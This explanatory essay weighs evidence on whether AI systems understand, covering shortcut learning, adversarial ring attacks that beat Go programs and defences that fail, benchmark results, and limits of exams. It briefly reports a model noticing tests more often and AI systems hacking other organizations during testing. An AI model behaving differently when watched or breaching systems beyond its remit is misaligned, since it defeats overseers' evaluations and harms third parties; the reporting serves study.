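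A pocket calculator understands nothing, but it is reliable for any sum that fits on its display. People make mistakes in long sums and in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which one question was about Ali, who is facing Chicago and turns right, so that Chicago is now to Ali's left. The researchers gave 70 people a second try at questions they had got wrong. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, so at least some of the errors were more than momentary slips.

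Understanding might help a system cope with new situations, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. How much it helps depends on how those situations differ from familiar ones.

### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those in which it is used. Using the two falling-object programs on the Moon would be a distribution shift. A ball there falls about 3.2 metres in 2 seconds, but LOOK-UP would still return its recorded 19.3 metres and EQUATION would calculate 19.6, both about six times too large. EQUATION's rule works on the Moon, but its answer would be wrong because it still uses the Earth's value for g.

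The two programs differ in how easily someone can correct them. Suppose an astronaut sees a ball fall 0.8 metres in one second. Rearranging the formula gives:

g = 2d / t² = (2 × 0.8) / 1² = 1.6

With this value, EQUATION correctly predicts a fall of 3.2 metres in 2 seconds and 5 metres in 2.5 seconds. The same observation corrects only one entry in LOOK-UP's table. But the astronaut had to notice that EQUATION was being used on the Moon, work out that g was the number to change, and look for a new value. Doing this is a large part of what people mean when they say someone understands falling objects.

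Developers also may not know which rule a trained network has learned. Suppose every photograph of a boat in the training data also shows water, and none of the other photographs do. The rules "boats have hulls" and "boats are next to water" would then both give perfect scores in training, just as plus and quus agree on every example so far. But they would give different answers for a boat on a trailer, away from water. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network learns a heuristic that works in training instead of the rule its developers wanted.

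A network may also give no sign that an input is unlike its training data. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes a 2015 paper in which researchers showed pure static to a leading image-recognition network that had been trained only on meaningful images. The network labelled one image of static a robin with more than 99.5% certainty, and others an armadillo and a peacock. A user who relied on low confidence as a warning would not have received one.

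A shortcut fails only when a change affects something the system relies on. The water rule would still work on photographs of a lake the network had never seen. The taxi networks are good evidence that an internal model can help, since the one with a usable map of Manhattan coped with many detours and the one without soon got lost.

### Go programs and the ring trick

Go is a board game in which players claim territory and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves exploited it.

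"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program, using a strange strategy. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used far more search than it needs to beat the best human players. The team's Go expert then learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

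*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to train KataGo on positions from the attack, which its developer had already begun to do. The trained program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training that used 8% as much computing as the defence, the attacker won 92% of the time with a slightly different version of its strategy. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

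The second defence was nine rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other's latest version. The final program won most of its games against every earlier attacker. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defence, won 81% of its games against it. Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the original type was bad at recognizing rings, but the transformer also lost to ring attacks.

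Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that the programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which rarely try anything like the ring strategy. Amateur players easily learn to recognize the rings, and the different versions of the attack look much alike to people. The programs seem to have learned each version separately without learning what the versions have in common, so in this respect KataGo is more like LOOK-UP than EQUATION.

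It would be odd to conclude that KataGo understands nothing about Go, since it beats strong players in a huge variety of positions it has never seen before. But its average results did not reveal the weakness. The attackers found it by searching for positions in which KataGo would fail, and an ordinary opponent might never come across one. Average results are therefore a poor guide to how a system will do against someone who can choose the situation, such as a fraudster trying to get past a bank's software.

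### Driverless cars at a closed freeway

Driverless cars encounter unusual situations even when nobody is trying to trick them. For example, several cars from one company might drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one of them might try to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

Almost any human driver would know what the patrol cars were there for, but the company's cars could still have a better safety record than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers are. Many human crashes happen because drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, not because they fail to understand the road, so a driverless car can misread a road closure and still be safer per mile.

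The safety record is the better guide to how driverless cars will handle an ordinary journey. It is less useful for predicting what they will do in the next unusual situation, partly because cars with the same software can share a weakness. If one of them misreads a road closure, others may do the same, whereas human drivers usually don't repeat one person's mistake.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

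Language models can also fail at things that people find easy. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

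The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model stayed right across repeated attempts and related versions of a question. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Some smaller or older models did far worse, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between the share of questions they sometimes got right and the share they got right every time.

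Occasional slips would explain much of the drop for the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The five best models also got at least one right answer in every group of questions, so they did not seem to lack any of the abilities altogether. The failures are therefore weaker evidence against understanding than they first appear, but they are still a problem for tasks that a model must get right every time.

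Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to people. Selecting questions this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often models fail at simple things in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a much larger weakness on pictures that people have to scan carefully. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. The people solved all five problems that involved counting tangled loops, and the models solved none. Newer models may do better.

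A model that miscounts loops may understand counting but be unable to see the loops clearly, much as a model can miscount the letters in "strawberry" because of how it receives the word. The cause of the error matters for deciding whether the model understands numbers, but it matters less to someone who needs the loops counted.

### Learning an unknown game

The tests so far look for failures, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can succeed at something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small computer games that its designers invented for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the games work.

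The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, move and collide. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Random button-pressing should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

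The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a fairly good human player:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the AI system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. A system scores higher if it works out the rules from a few observations, as the astronaut did with one falling ball, than if it tries everything.

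The foundation says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants.

The table shows how scores changed during 2026. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. In the other setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

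| Month | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ partly in memory. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notepad would also play worse. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts settings that are available to every user and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to setups that contain knowledge about the games. One such setup raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

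ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model also wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its moves. In one game, its notes recorded the level, which way a hub was pointing and the lengths of various mechanisms.

This looks like building a world model, and there is some reason to think the notes mattered. In the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, the notes are all that the model keeps from earlier moves, so if it makes good use of something it learned earlier in a game, it almost certainly got it from the notes. By contrast, Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 apparently played no part in producing the answer.

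### How new were the games?

A high score is less impressive if the developers trained the model on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests, in which a system sees a few examples of a coloured pattern changing and has to work out the rule. Those tests represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 without telling it which number stood for which colour, the model still used the right colours in its reasoning, probably because it had seen a lot of similar puzzles.

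A good score on those puzzles does not require a general-purpose model either. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning team, says a system built on open-source AI solved 91.25% of the second version of the test without internet access in a 2026 competition.

To make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. A company could still prepare by inventing many games of the same general kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive and was pleased to see a model build explicit world models, which he had long argued AI would need. He said the key question was how robust the ability is. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, had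 said before any model did well that a perfect score would not mean human-level general intelligence. People who say the same now are therefore not simply changing the standard because a model did well.

Results from robotics suggest that success with new games does not carry over to every kind of task. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. After some practice runs, the researchers changed details such as the room's layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 out of 100, and all nine models navigated a warehouse perfectly. But none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and they put only five dishes in a dishwasher in 90 attempts.

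The main difficulty was grasping objects, so the changes to the room may have had little to do with these failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10. As with the two setups for ARC-AGI-3, a failure may come from the equipment around a model rather than the model itself.

### Proofs of open problems

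Open problems in mathematics are a particularly good test of whether AI systems can go beyond their training data, because no model can have memorized a solution that nobody has found. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. In November, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

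Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. In a language such as Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program verifies this. This program understands no mathematics in any ordinary sense, but it finds faulty steps more reliably than a human referee. It cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to read the statement.

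Nobody had solved these problems before, but the models' training had included a great deal of mathematics and practice on many problems with known answers. A proof of an open problem therefore shows that a model can use what it has learned in new ways, but not how it would perform in a subject that its training had barely covered.

### Search and automatic checking

Sceptics argue that the successes in mathematics can be explained without much understanding. On this view, a model generates many attempts, a program throws out the wrong ones, and people see only what is left. Training works similarly, since it rewards attempts that pass an automatic check. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in March 2026 that models can automate a task if they have enough knowledge of the subject and there is an exact way to check answers.

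This explains a lot about where AI has improved fastest. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes a similar argument by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that a system's ability to verify the result is what matters for training.

But checking helps only if something produces attempts worth checking. There are far too many possible proofs to try at random, just as there are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build Block's table of them. Mathematicians also try many ideas and discard the ones that fail, and nobody takes this as evidence that they don't understand mathematics. The explanation fits ARC-AGI-3 even less well, because every attempt in a game uses up an action and lowers the score.

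These replies don't refute the more modest claim that models do much better where answers are easy to check. People can accept this claim without dismissing AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly models improve.

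AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers some evidence of a gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. It describes an experiment in which researchers took the main questions of two unpublished AI research papers and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts.

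The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with more than half of one budget unused. No proof checker could have corrected these failures, because they were failures of judgment about what is worth doing.

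Two cases are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a report on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often has trouble working out what its user wants.

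The gap has at least two possible explanations. Models may lack a general understanding that people bring to any task, and make up for it where they can practise with exact feedback. Or they may understand open-ended work much as they do mathematics, but have had less useful practice at it, just as people need years of experience and criticism to develop judgment. Both explanations predict the models' weak results on open-ended work, so those results do not show which is right. If the first is right, progress on this work will stall unless someone builds a checker for each task, whereas if the second is right, it will continue as models get more useful practice. Newsroom America reports that the central question for METR's new tests is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to score.

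Melanie Mitchell, who with David Krakauer described the debate over understanding in 2023, thinks that researchers still lack good ways to measure what AI systems can do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that does not work like a human's. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Babies and animals cannot explain their answers, so careful experimenters change the task to rule out simpler explanations, as Pfungst did with the horse Clever Hans.

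### Why exams for people can mislead

Exams work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also count the mugs in a photograph, so examiners don't need to test that. AI systems have different combinations of abilities. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it, and a model that proves theorems may fail at loading a dishwasher. A high score is still good evidence that a system can answer similar questions, but it is much weaker evidence of the other abilities an employer would infer from the same score in a person.

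The exams' official answers can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that understood the physics would lose marks on these questions, and a model that matched every official answer would probably have seen the answers before.

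Asking a question several times gives information that a single score does not. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model could get this result by being right about 91% of the time on every question, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62, or by always answering 62.5% of the questions correctly and always failing the rest. A user could catch most mistakes in the first case by asking again and comparing the answers, but in the second the model might repeat the same wrong answer each time.

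Changing a question's wording or details, as researchers did with the ball and the box, helps with the second kind of error, because a shortcut that works for one version may not work for another. If a system has to deal with hostile people, testers also need to search deliberately for its failures, as the Go researchers did.

Even a long run of correct answers leaves some doubt. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰). This calculation applies only if the questions resemble those the system will get in use. A good result may also not carry over to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it notices a test. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested than the previous model did.

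Knowing how a system works can help testers decide what to test. Researchers who found that some models looked only one digit ahead when adding could predict which sums the models would get wrong. They could not have predicted this from a general claim that the models do or do not understand addition.

### Checking the answer instead of the system

Whether an AI system understands anything matters much less when someone can check its answers independently. A mathematician can trust a proof that passes a proof checker, whatever wrote it. A traveller can call the restaurant to find out whether an AI agent made the reservation.

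Many answers are harder to check. One example, from The Straits Times, is a set of structural calculations that look fine for a building that will collapse in the first storm. Checking such calculations may take as much expertise as doing them, and a rare mistake could be disastrous. As AI systems take on harder work, more of their output will be this hard to check. Taylor (2026), who runs an AI company and previously set up the US government's centre for AI standards, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their capabilities. He calls for public, standardized tests.

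Whether an AI system understands anything matters most in practice when nobody can easily check its work. Users then have to rely more on the system's record with similar tasks. Evidence that it uses a sound method also becomes more valuable, because it gives some reason to expect success in untested cases.

### Harm without understanding

AI systems can be dangerous even if they understand nothing. Some people disagree, and Shalizi compared fear of language models to having nightmares about library card catalogues. Taylor notes that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had hacked other organizations' systems during testing. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level it reserves for the most dangerous abilities.

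Whether these systems understood what they were doing makes no difference to the organizations they broke into. A computer virus can shut down a hospital without understanding anything. The damage a system can do depends on its capabilities and on what people have connected it to.

Understanding would not make a system safe, either. A model that understood computer networks better would make fewer mistakes both in defending them and in attacking them.
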